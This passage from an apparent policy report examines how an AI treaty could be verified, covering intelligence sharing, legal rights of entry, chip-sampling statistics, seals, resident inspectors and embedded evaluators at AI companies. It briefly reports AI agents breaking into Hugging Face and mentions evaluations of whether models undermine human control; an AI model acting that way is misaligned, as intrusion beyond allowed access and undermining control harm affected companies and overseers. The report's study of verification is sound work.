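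Iraq had already been obstructing the inspectors, and the revelations let it say truthfully that inspections had been used for spying. UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998 and never returned, and Iraq was still citing the espionage in a letter to the UN in September 2002. UNSCOM's successor, led by Blix, employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. Blix also insisted that intelligence flow only one way, from governments to the inspectors.

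An AI inspectorate would need both rules even more than UNSCOM did. UNSCOM's inspectors could expose troop movements, but an inspector inside a leading laboratory might be able to copy a model that its rival wants. If either party suspected inspectors of doing this, it would have a strong reason to close its data centers to them.

### Tips, analysts and commercial images

Baker and colleagues would leave spying to national agencies, which have decades of experience. An international body that ran its own spies would create new risks for its members.

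The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended in August 2026 that American agencies work out where foreign rivals keep their computing capacity and how they use it. It expects intelligence to be especially important if governments reach an agreement before devices that monitor chips are ready.

An inspectorate still has to decide what to do with the results, and how much to find out for itself.

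| Choice | What it gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Receive tips only | Little cost and access to secret evidence | States decide where it looks |
| Employ its own analysts | It can test tips and notice patterns in declarations | Analysts may remain loyal to their governments |
| Buy commercial images | Evidence that it can show to everyone | Small or disguised sites may escape notice |

Hiring analysts and buying images work best together, because analysts without images would have to trust whatever photographs a government supplied, and images are of little use without people who can read them. Buying images was possible even during the North Korean crisis, when, Doyle reported, researchers at King's College London paid £1,500 each for pictures of the nuclear complex and found signs of extensive building work. Today, even at $300 per square kilometer, a picture covering 25 square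 kilometers around a suspected data center would cost $7,500, so an AI inspectorate could afford to check every serious tip this way.

*Article X* of a draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligence, would have one division of the inspectorate receive information from governments. Parties would accept the usual ban on interfering with satellites and also promise not to deliberately hide activities from them. Under the reference agreement, such a promise would make disguising a data center a breach in itself, and the disguise could be easier to prove than a forbidden training run.

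None of this fully answers the fear that powerful states would choose what the inspectorate sees. Russian diplomats criticized the IAEA's approach as "intelligence-driven", and Hibbs asks how Russia could be sure that the United States would not use bad information as cover for interference. A state can also make intelligence public to pressure the agency. Hibbs writes that in 2012 officials from a country hostile to Iran leaked a document on Iran's alleged weapons work to the Associated Press, while the IAEA's members were arguing about the agency's use of outside information.

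LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes a proposal that would require the IAEA to disclose the source of any outside information and defend the information in an open board discussion. The accused state could then answer publicly. This would make fabrication riskier, but it would also discourage intelligence agencies from sharing anything that might expose an informant.

An AI treaty might do better to let secret intelligence trigger questions, image purchases or a request for a visit, but never to find a breach on that basis alone. The inspectorate would have to confirm the claim with evidence that all members could examine. It could keep its informants' identities secret, but intelligence agencies would have to tell a few cleared analysts whether their reports shared a source.

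That rule guards against false accusations, but a state can also mislead inspectors by withholding intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, because each wants to catch the other. This works less well if a hidden data center is in a country friendly to one of them and the other hasn't noticed it. The inspectorate could reserve perhaps a third of its budget for searches that no government had requested, and choose some of the locations at random.

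## Obtaining the consent of states and the legal right to enter companies

A government can photograph a suspected data center from orbit without permission, but inspectors need the host state's consent to visit it. If a company owns the building, inspectors also need a right under domestic law to enter. States that wanted an agreement have often refused the inspections it depended on.

### Why willing states refuse

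A state may want to keep inspectors out even if it does not plan to cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that access that shows whether a state is complying may also show an adversary how to attack it. Monitoring therefore has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would gain by breaking the agreement.

Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches. If we leave out the discount that they apply to future payoffs, complying is worthwhile when

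[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of cheating succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitors detect a round that hasn't succeeded. S is the largest reward the agreement can offer for complying, which the cheat loses once the other side finds out. G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose λ is 0.2, G is 50, k is 1 and S is 20. Complying is then worthwhile if monitors detect at least 31 percent of such rounds. If satellites detect only 20 percent, inspections could make up the difference. But inspections may show the monitoring state where to strike, which improves its prospects in a conflict. That state would then want a larger share of the agreement's benefits in return for keeping to it, leaving less to reward the other side. If S falls to 10, monitors have to detect 88 percent, which may take even more intrusive inspections. In some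 rivalries, no level of inspection is acceptable to both states.

Between the world wars, British officials worried that arms inspections could expose their country's military weakness. Allied supervisors had checked Germany's disarmament after 1919, so the British and French governments knew that inspections could verify limits on armies and air forces. But the Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how far some British stocks of war material had run down. France might then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The naval treaties did not need inspections because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship.

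Coe and Vaynman explain Iraq's obstruction of UN inspectors in a similar way. The inspectors wanted to enter presidential palaces large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam Hussein lived in them, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. In captured recordings of his meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Other investigators put more weight on Saddam's wish to keep Iran uncertain about his weapons. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons.

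Negotiators can sometimes make inspections easier to accept by narrowing what inspectors see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, then concluded that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It later proposed monitoring a single missile plant, with a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leadership, can make rivals more willing to reach arms control agreements, including some with intensive verification.

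### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 dispute over test-ban inspections, which Daley uses as a warning for AI negotiators, was about espionage as well as the number of inspections. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections in August 1960, when the United States wanted 20. The Soviet Union withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The American ambassador in Moscow reported in July 1962 that Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that the United States wanted to locate his missiles (State Department, *Editorial Note* on the ambassador's talks).

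Khrushchev renewed the offer in December 1962, apparently after a misunderstanding. He thought the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four inspections might be enough. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that Dean had mentioned eight to ten, down from an earlier demand for twelve to twenty. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying while inspectors traveled to a site. He gave no specific solution for a suspicious tremor near a secret defense installation, writing only that the two sides could work something out.

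By April 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven inspections a year. A joint letter from Kennedy and British prime minister Harold Macmillan describes a second deadlock (State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963)). Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number first and expected the procedures to follow easily. Kennedy and Macmillan doubted that anyone could settle the number before knowing what inspectors would be allowed to do. They also mentioned a proposal from neutral countries to set one quota for several years, so that a government could use more inspections in a suspicious year. On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow negotiations. The resulting treaty did not ban underground tests, which then became routine.

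In March 1963 The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that the difference between three and seven inspections could not matter much to either the United States or the Soviet Union. How much it matters depends on the number of suspicious events. If one of 100 unexplained tremors is a bomb and inspectors choose at random, three visits have a 3 percent chance of reaching it and seven have a 7 percent chance. The search for data centers in Norland ended with 11 buildings. If only one of those were a hidden data center, three visits would have a 27 percent chance of finding it and seven would have a 64 percent chance. Better screening therefore makes each visit more useful to inspectors and gives a government that wants to keep them out more reason to resist it.

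Negotiators of an AI treaty would do better to settle the inspection procedures before the number of inspections, as Kennedy and Macmillan wanted. A government that knows inspectors can only count chips may accept more visits than one that fears they will see its software.

### How separable military and civilian uses are

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use each technology. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

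| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognize | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several agreements, the first without inspections | Warships and aircraft: limits checked from outside or through restricted visits |
| Military use is hard to recognize | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections | Satellites since about 1970, drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

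A technology can move between these groups. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched satellites and nuclear missiles with the same rockets from similar pads. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets, so American negotiators dropped the demand. Satellites moved in the opposite direction, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

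Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the worst group, which they call the "dead zone". They expect military and civilian systems to differ mainly in their code, which neither side will want to show. They suggest regulating how states use such technology instead of what they have, although others could then respond only after the damage was done.

Their pessimism fits a ban on military AI better than it fits the reference agreement. The computation threshold applies to every training run, so inspectors don't have to decide whether a model is military. They still have to tell a large training run from other work, and the second problem remains in full. In War on the Rocks, Daley places AI clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster is a large physical installation that needs power, cooling and chips from a few suppliers, but it may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and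 the armed forces at the same time.

### Stolen models, military work and target lists

Inspectors with access to an AI laboratory's computers could copy its most valuable asset, the weights (trained numerical parameters) of its models. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and whoever copies them gets the model without paying to train it. The United States already accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The risk of theft is a strong objection to letting inspectors use a laboratory's computers, but a weak one to letting them count chips. However, a chip count can't show whether a forbidden training run took place.

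Military work is harder to separate from an inspection. To check a declared run, a monitor might ask how the chips are connected, how busy they are and how much data moves between them. Daley points out that the answers could show how quickly a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. Even summary figures could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments if someone collected them for long enough and combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. A party also has to consider what better AI systems might infer from the same records in ten years.

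Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. The inspected party should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on their promise to ignore everything else. He considers this unproven against a determined government.

States may also fear that declaring a site would help an enemy bomb it. On 1 March 2026, Iran attacked two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The damage caused regional outages. Iran later threatened the Stargate data center in the Emirates but did not strike it.

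These were commercial sites, and no AI treaty had required anyone to declare them. Company announcements and public databases already reveal where many of the largest data centers are, so a register would add little to the danger they face. It would add more for military clusters, or if it included details such as which cooling plant or power line a site can't run without. The register could list a site's total power capacity and leave those details to on-site inspections.

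### Whether Chinese compliance can be verified

David Sacks, a senior adviser to President Trump on AI, told Fox News in September 2026 that the United States could not verify whether China honored any AI commitment, whereas it could verify the Soviet Union's nuclear commitments. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, as quoted by the Associated Press.

States need verification because they don't trust each other, so lack of trust is a poor argument against it. Scher and colleagues made verification central to their draft treaty because they assumed that the parties would not trust each other. Sacks's other claim, that verification is impossible, is a more serious objection.

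In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published a more hopeful paper by Shih and colleagues, a group of twelve that includes Chinese and American scholars. They propose turning broad goals into specific claims that someone can check, and discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, and they don't claim that a complete system is ready, so their paper is compatible with a weaker version of what Sacks said.

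For the reference agreement, the public evidence supports that weaker version. Analysts can watch a 100-megawatt data center being built, but they can't yet rule out a hidden cluster large enough for a forbidden run. Sacks's comparison with the Soviet Union leaves out how much verification improved during the Cold War. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964 but similar talks succeeded a few years later, a change Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites. "Any AI commitment" is also too broad, because it would include a promise to declare the largest sites, which satellites can already check fairly well.

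The United States and China distrust each other. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that the United States must first show that its safety rules work on its own companies. China would presumably want to inspect American laboratories as well, and the United States would have to make this legally possible.

### Clauses that protect outside monitoring

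Whatever the parties decide about visits, they will depend heavily on national technical means, such as their own satellites. The usual model for protecting such means is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or impede them through deliberate concealment, though neither had to change its normal construction practices. The promise covered only monitoring consistent with international law, so it did not protect a spy inside a factory.

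*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examined 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. All ten clauses against interfering with monitoring and all seven bans on concealment were in bilateral treaties. The reference agreement could copy these clauses, but they would not bind a third country such as Malaysia, where a Chinese or American company might train its model. Host countries would need to sign a protocol with the same clauses. The clauses should also cover commercial satellites, because an inspectorate would buy its images from companies and the traditional wording protects only the parties' own systems.

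The exception for normal construction would cause arguments. Some builders normally put substations indoors and design data centers without visible fans, so a violator could do the same and claim it was hiding nothing. The treaty could let the parties build as they like but require them to explain any large building whose electricity use doesn't match its visible equipment.

An AI treaty could also ask the parties to make satellite monitoring easier. Under the INF Treaty, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs over missile launchers at certain bases within six hours. An AI treaty could similarly require an operator that has declared a cluster idle to switch it off while a satellite with a thermal camera passes overhead.

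### From a treaty right to a company's door

A treaty binds governments, but companies own most of the chips, so in the United States, Congress would have to pass an implementing law. Its 1998 law for the Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model because it sets out what happens when an owner turns inspectors away. Under the U.S. Code, the government must first ask the owner or operator for consent, and the owner can refuse without giving a reason.

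| Situation | What the chemical weapons law requires | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The owner consents | No warrant | Inspectors can enter on the agreed terms |
| The owner refuses a routine inspection | An administrative warrant, which a judge must issue promptly if the government's affidavit meets the legal conditions | The government needs no evidence of a breach |
| The owner refuses a challenge inspection | A criminal search warrant based on probable cause | The government has to show a judge why it suspects this site |

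The two kinds of warrant reflect the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with the owner of an Idaho electrical and plumbing business who had refused to let a workplace safety inspector into its private area without a warrant. The Court added that the agency could get a warrant without evidence against that business, for instance by showing that it had chosen the business under a general and neutral plan. It also recognized exceptions to the warrant requirement for industries with a long history of close regulation, such as liquor and firearms. AI developers have no such history, so Congress should expect inspectors to need warrants.

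Treaty drafters can make routine warrants easier to get by requiring the inspectorate to choose sites according to a published rule. Each year, for example, it might visit every declared cluster above 50,000 H100-equivalents and a random tenth of the others.

Challenge inspections are harder to arrange. A criminal warrant authorizes a search for evidence of a crime, so the implementing law would have to make it a crime to run an undeclared cluster. The government would also have to show the judge its evidence, which it may have received from a foreign intelligence agency. Courts don't define probable cause as a percentage, but the Norland example shows how much the strength of a lead can vary. A lead from the image classifier alone had a 0.9 percent chance of being real, and no judge should accept that. After all the checks, the chance was 55 percent, which would support a much stronger application.

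### National security exclusions

Governments can also exempt their own sites from inspection. The 1998 American law lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no general right to refuse challenge inspections. Other members can cite this law as a precedent.

The United States has a similar exclusion in its Additional Protocol with the IAEA, an agreement on wider nuclear inspections that took effect in 2009. The exclusion keeps inspectors away from activities of direct national security significance, and from places and information associated with them. This does little to weaken the nuclear inspection system, because the United States is already known to have nuclear weapons and accepted the protocol largely to show other countries that its civilian industry would bear the same burden as theirs.

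The same exclusion would ruin the reference agreement, because a government could do a forbidden run at an excluded military site. The parties could compromise by limiting how much computing power each could exclude. If the limit were 2,500 H100-equivalents in total, a party's excluded chips would take more than three years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Defense ministries would probably ask for a much higher limit. Verifiers would also have to estimate the size of the excluded sites from outside, and they could easily miss some smaller ones.

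### Trade secrets and liability for leaks

Companies worry more about their competitors. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, as Vaynman and Volpe found in American records. But they also saw an advantage in showing Moscow, through inspections, that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. An AI company has less reason to accept the risk than a state does, because the company bears the loss if its secrets leak, while the state gets most of the security benefit.

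A company harmed by a leak would have trouble suing the inspectorate. International organizations usually have immunity from national courts, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspecting organization is not liable when its staff breach confidentiality. Congress dealt with this in 1998 by letting companies sue the US government for harm that inspectors cause and telling the government to try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The Senate also insisted that chemical samples taken in the United States stay there for analysis. An AI law could apply the same condition to computer logs.

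Compensation may work less well for AI. A stolen chemical process can cost one company its profits, but a stolen model could also help a rival state, which no payment would undo. It would also be difficult to prove that an inspector stole the model, since the laboratory would still have its own copy and hackers could have taken one too. The company might have to show when the inspector had access and what left the building, which is another reason to let the host record everything that inspectors collect.

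### Existing powers over developers and data centers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, appoint experts to evaluate a model and request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These provisions don't give the Commission a general right to enter a data center and count chips. National authorities can inspect large cloud and data center operators on site under NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive. They could use the same staff and procedures for an AI treaty, but the law would have to change first because the directive covers cybersecurity.

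China's rules on generative AI already let regulators inspect a company's training data and algorithms, according to Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express. But the rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China, so a model that a ministry or laboratory trained for its own use could fall outside them. Police rules that took effect in 2018 also gave officers the power to enter data centers for cybersecurity checks. The Chinese government would probably find it easier to get inspectors into companies than to get their findings out of the country. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval, so the government would need to make clear that an inspectorate could receive what the treaty allowed.

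The United States has less to build on. President Biden's reporting order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that let the president demand information and inspect premises to administer the act. Congress has to renew it periodically, and a later president can drop any reporting program based on it, as President Trump did. State audit requirements, such as the one in Illinois, can bring outsiders into a company, but giving foreign inspectors a right of entry would take a federal law.

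| | Closest existing power | What the reference agreement would still need |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Access to models and records; cybersecurity inspections of large data centers | A right to check chips and training runs, including at military sites |
| China | Inspection of training data and algorithms behind public services | Coverage of non-public models, and permission to share findings abroad |
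| United States | State rules for developers and emergency economic powers | A federal law on entry, warrants and compensation |

None of these powers extends to foreign inspectors. Companies could admit some before the law changes, since no warrant is needed when an American owner consents. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories with continuing access to training. Similar contracts could give treaty inspectors some early practice at declared sites, but not access to hidden clusters, whose owners would not sign them.

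## Inspecting declared data centers

In a routine inspection, inspectors compare a site's declaration with what they find there. They can show that the declaration is false, but they learn little about undeclared sites.

Suppose an inspectorate sends a team to a data center in Norland. The center's owner has declared 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers of eight chips each, and says all the chips run existing models for customers. Norland's law already gives the inspectors a right to enter.

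| Step | Question it answers | What it leaves open | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site agreement | What may inspectors see, and how? | Whether the declaration is true | The owner leaves buildings off the plan |
| Notice | Will the right staff and records be ready? | What the site did before the notice | Trucks come and go overnight |
| Arrival | Does the owner let the team in on time? | The reason for any delay | Guards keep the team waiting for hours |
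| Floor plans | Do the halls match the drawings? | What the chips compute | Cables disappear into a wall with no room behind it on the plan |
| Chip count | Are the declared chips there? | Whether the owner has more elsewhere | Empty servers, or serial numbers from another site |
| Power and network | Do the chips explain the load, and could they train one model together? | Which model they run | The site draws 130 megawatts and the chips explain 100 |
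| Seals and cameras | Did anyone move equipment between visits? | What the running chips did | A broken seal or a gap in the recording |
| Records | Do the logs agree with the meters? | Whether someone falsified both | Heavy power use on days logged as idle |
| Exit and report | Which questions remain? | Whether a discrepancy was deliberate | The owner won't explain a discrepancy |

### Preparing the visit

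The IAEA negotiates a facility attachment for each nuclear site, a document that sets out how inspections will work there. A data center would need a similar document, with floor plans, a list of sensitive areas, rules on photographs and a method for choosing which chips to check. It should cover every building inside the fence, so that a violator couldn't hide work in a building next to the ones being inspected, as Iraq did at Tuwaitha.

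Builders can make data centers easier to inspect. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA publishes guidelines for designing nuclear facilities that are simple to inspect. A data center could have serial numbers readable from the aisle and electricity meters in a room outside the halls. The MIRI draft also asks parties to avoid putting AI chips in the same facilities as unrelated computers.

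An operator can stop a training run within minutes, so even a few hours' notice is enough to hide one, and inspectors have to rely on meters and records for what happened earlier. With longer notice, the operator could also truck in borrowed servers to fill empty racks. The INF Treaty required the host to stop moving missiles out of a site soon after inspectors had named it, and an AI treaty could freeze deliveries and removals in the same way. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours.

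### How many chips to check

Nobody can open 12,500 servers in one visit, so inspectors check a random sample. Nuclear inspectors use this formula to decide how large it should be:

n = N(1 − b^(1/r))

Here N is the number of items declared, r is the number missing or false, b is the accepted chance of missing them all, and n is the number to check. A sample of n items has a 1 − n/N chance of missing any particular missing or false item, and a chance of about (1 − n/N)^r of missing all r. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula. The exact chance of missing them all is slightly lower, so the formula gives a slightly larger sample than needed.

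For the site in Norland, N is 100,000. The table accepts a 5 percent chance of missing every false chip.

| Chips missing or false | Checks needed | Time those chips would need to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 60 | 19 months |
| 1,000 | about 300 | 8 years |
| 100 | about 2,950 | 79 years |
| 10 | about 25,900 | 790 years |

Finding the last few missing chips is very expensive and, under the reference agreement, hardly worthwhile. But small losses at several sites can add up. If Norland had six such data centers and took 1,000 chips from each, it could complete a forbidden run in 16 months. To catch this, inspectors need only check one chip in 2,000 at every site, which comes to 300 checks in all rather than 300 per site. That gives them a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one of the 6,000 missing chips, however Norland divides the losses.

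These results depend on several assumptions, most importantly that inspectors choose what to inspect at random, after the host can no longer move anything. If the host suggests which aisles to visit, the calculation no longer applies. Both sides could help generate the random numbers, which would also reassure the owner that inspectors weren't targeting a particular customer's machines.

Inspectors also have to recognize false chips. A violator might replace a chip with an empty case, an older chip with a copied label or a broken chip. If inspectors would notice only half of these, they need twice as many checks, or about 600 if there are 1,000 false chips. If they would notice none, no sample is large enough. Reading serial numbers through the operator's software is quick, but the operator could make the software report false ones. Inspectors could instead open a server, compare its labels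 with the manufacturer's records and time a short test calculation.

Inspectors should visit about 300 different servers rather than open 38 and count all eight chips in each, for a total of 304. A violator would probably remove whole servers, and 1,000 chips fill only 125 of the 12,500 servers. A sample of 38 servers would miss all 125 about 68 percent of the time. At ten minutes per server, three pairs of inspectors could check 300 in roughly two working days. If opening a server would interrupt a customer's work, inspectors could seal it and return at the next planned pause.

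If inspectors find one false server in a sample of 300, the best estimate is about 40 false servers in the whole data center, but the true number could plausibly be anything from one to more than 200. That is a reason to take a larger sample before accusing anyone.

### Power, cables, seals and records

A meter on the main supply gives a much better figure for a site's power use than an estimate from satellite images. If the site draws 130 megawatts and its 100,000 declared H100s account for only 100, it may have another 30,000 chips or an inefficient cooling system. Walking through the halls can help inspectors tell which. But the total could match the declaration even if the site has hidden chips, because the operator could slow down the declared ones to compensate. Inspectors would also have to check for generators that bypass the meter.

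Power use is poor evidence of what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would have difficulty using it to distinguish kinds of work when a state is trying to deceive them. The network connections are more useful for checking Norland's declaration, because chips that train a large model together normally exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers but not the updates that chips exchange during training.

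Inspectors could check this arrangement by tracing cables and testing connection speeds, without reading anyone's data. The arrangement would be less reassuring if developers learned to train large models with much less communication. It also wouldn't work at a site with a declared training run, because the run needs the fast connections.

Seals can show whether someone has opened a door, a rack or a store of scrapped chips between visits. Inspectors photograph each seal's unique markings and compare them when they return. Cameras at the loading bay can record equipment coming and going. The IAEA uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. But nuclear material can sit untouched for years, while a data center constantly needs repairs. If technicians replaced one chip in a thousand each week, they would break up to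 100 seals a week at the Norland site. Seals are therefore better suited to idle racks and unused doors than to working servers.

Only the records cover what the chips did before the visit. Inspectors could pick days at random and compare the operator's job logs with meter readings and repair records, but there may be too much material for them to check. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers later spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers said the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Treaty inspectors would face the same problem, and the operator might also have forged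 the logs.

Before leaving, the team should go through its findings with the owner and record any objections. Its report should give the size of the sample and the number of false chips the team could have missed. It should not state that the declaration is correct, because a sample cannot prove that.

### Managed access

Owners will worry that inspectors will see unrelated secrets. Managed access lets the host hide them if it offers another way to answer the inspectors' question. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, allows a host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers during a challenge inspection. It also lets the host ask inspectors to choose a random sample of rooms if it doesn't want to open them all. Logging off computers is less helpful in a data center because inspectors are there to check the computers.

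| What the owner wants to protect | What inspectors need to know | A possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nothing about their content | Inspectors never connect their own devices to the servers |
| Customers' identities | How much computing each job used | The operator replaces names with code numbers |
| The network design | Whether separate groups of chips have fast connections | Inspectors test a random sample of cables |
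| A bank's private servers | Whether they include a large AI cluster | Inspectors measure the power going into the bank's enclosure |

In the bank's case, an enclosure that can draw only 50 kilowatts can power no more than about 50 H100s, so inspectors can rule out a large cluster without examining the servers.

The inspectors' equipment can cause a dispute too. The owner may suspect that a scanner copies data, while the inspectors won't trust a scanner that the owner supplies. The inspectors could bring two identical scanners and let the owner choose one to keep and take apart. They would use the other and leave it behind so that it couldn't carry data out.

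These arrangements protect both sides only if inspectors follow them and the owner doesn't abuse them. A useful rule would be to keep a question open in the report until the owner has answered it in some way. An owner could still refuse to open a room, but wouldn't get a clean report by refusing.

Baker and colleagues hope that sensors and network taps will eventually reduce this conflict by comparing a cluster's activity with its declared work and revealing only whether the two match. The technical problems are still unsolved, so for now inspectors would have to either see more than they should or learn too little to verify the declaration.

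### Visits or permanent presence

Suppose inspectors arrive at random times, on average once every 90 days. The chance of no visit in a period of t days is e^(−t/90). A forbidden run on 10,000 H100s takes 290 days, so it would have only a 4 percent chance of avoiding a visit. On 100,000 H100s it takes 29 days and would have a 72 percent chance. Inspectors would have to come about every ten days to reduce that chance to 5 percent, and it would be simpler to keep them on site.

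The best-known example of resident inspectors comes from the INF Treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile, which the Soviet Union had assembled at Votkinsk, but allowed the factory to keep making the SS-25, which looked similar from the outside.

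The inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, and in some cases x-ray it, but they couldn't enter the factory. This worked because a missile has to leave the factory to be of military use, and the gate was the only place inspectors could detect it.

A team at a data center's gate could similarly check every server that entered or left. That would keep the chip count accurate between visits and reveal much less than a walk through the halls. But a forbidden training run can use chips already inside, and the finished model can leave over the network. Resident inspectors would therefore also need to see power meters, network connections and job records, each of which reveals more about the owner's business.

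Closer supervision has domestic precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. But they work for the plant's own government, so the owner doesn't have to worry about a foreign rival. Resident treaty inspectors would have much more time than visiting inspectors to copy a model and to become friendly with the people they were supposed to check.

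The MIRI draft calls for continuous verification at every declared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, using inspectors, cameras, sensors and repeated calculations. If these methods can't show that a cluster is complying, its owner has to switch it off. The draft allows fewer foreign visitors and more automatic equipment at sites that matter to national security. Scher and Thiergart explain that these plans rely heavily on people because many of the devices are not ready, and physical access can often make up for that.

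Harack and colleagues, at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, rely more on equipment. They propose installing special verification hardware in data centers and building another data center, checked by all parties, where sensitive calculations could run without exposing the data. They think rules about what data centers compute can't be verified today, but expect that they could be after five years of serious effort. Their plan suits governments that would rather let in equipment than foreign engineers, though people would still have to check and install the hardware.

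The reference agreement could begin with resident teams at the few largest sites and random visits to the rest. At a rate of one visit every 90 days, the chance of missing a run rises above 5 percent once a site has more than about 11,000 H100s. Larger sites would need more frequent visits or a resident team. These figures are the best case for visits alone, because even a team present throughout a run may still fail to recognize it.

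### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised a form of continuous access. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents,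 but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted information. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three planned levels need its approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its first agreements with four outside groups in November. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators may receive saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the task. The tasks are narrow:

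- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine human control.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behavior such as deception.
- METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, under a preliminary agreement, its monitoring systems.
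- Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Critics say this is much less than employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo and choose which staff Apollo speaks to.

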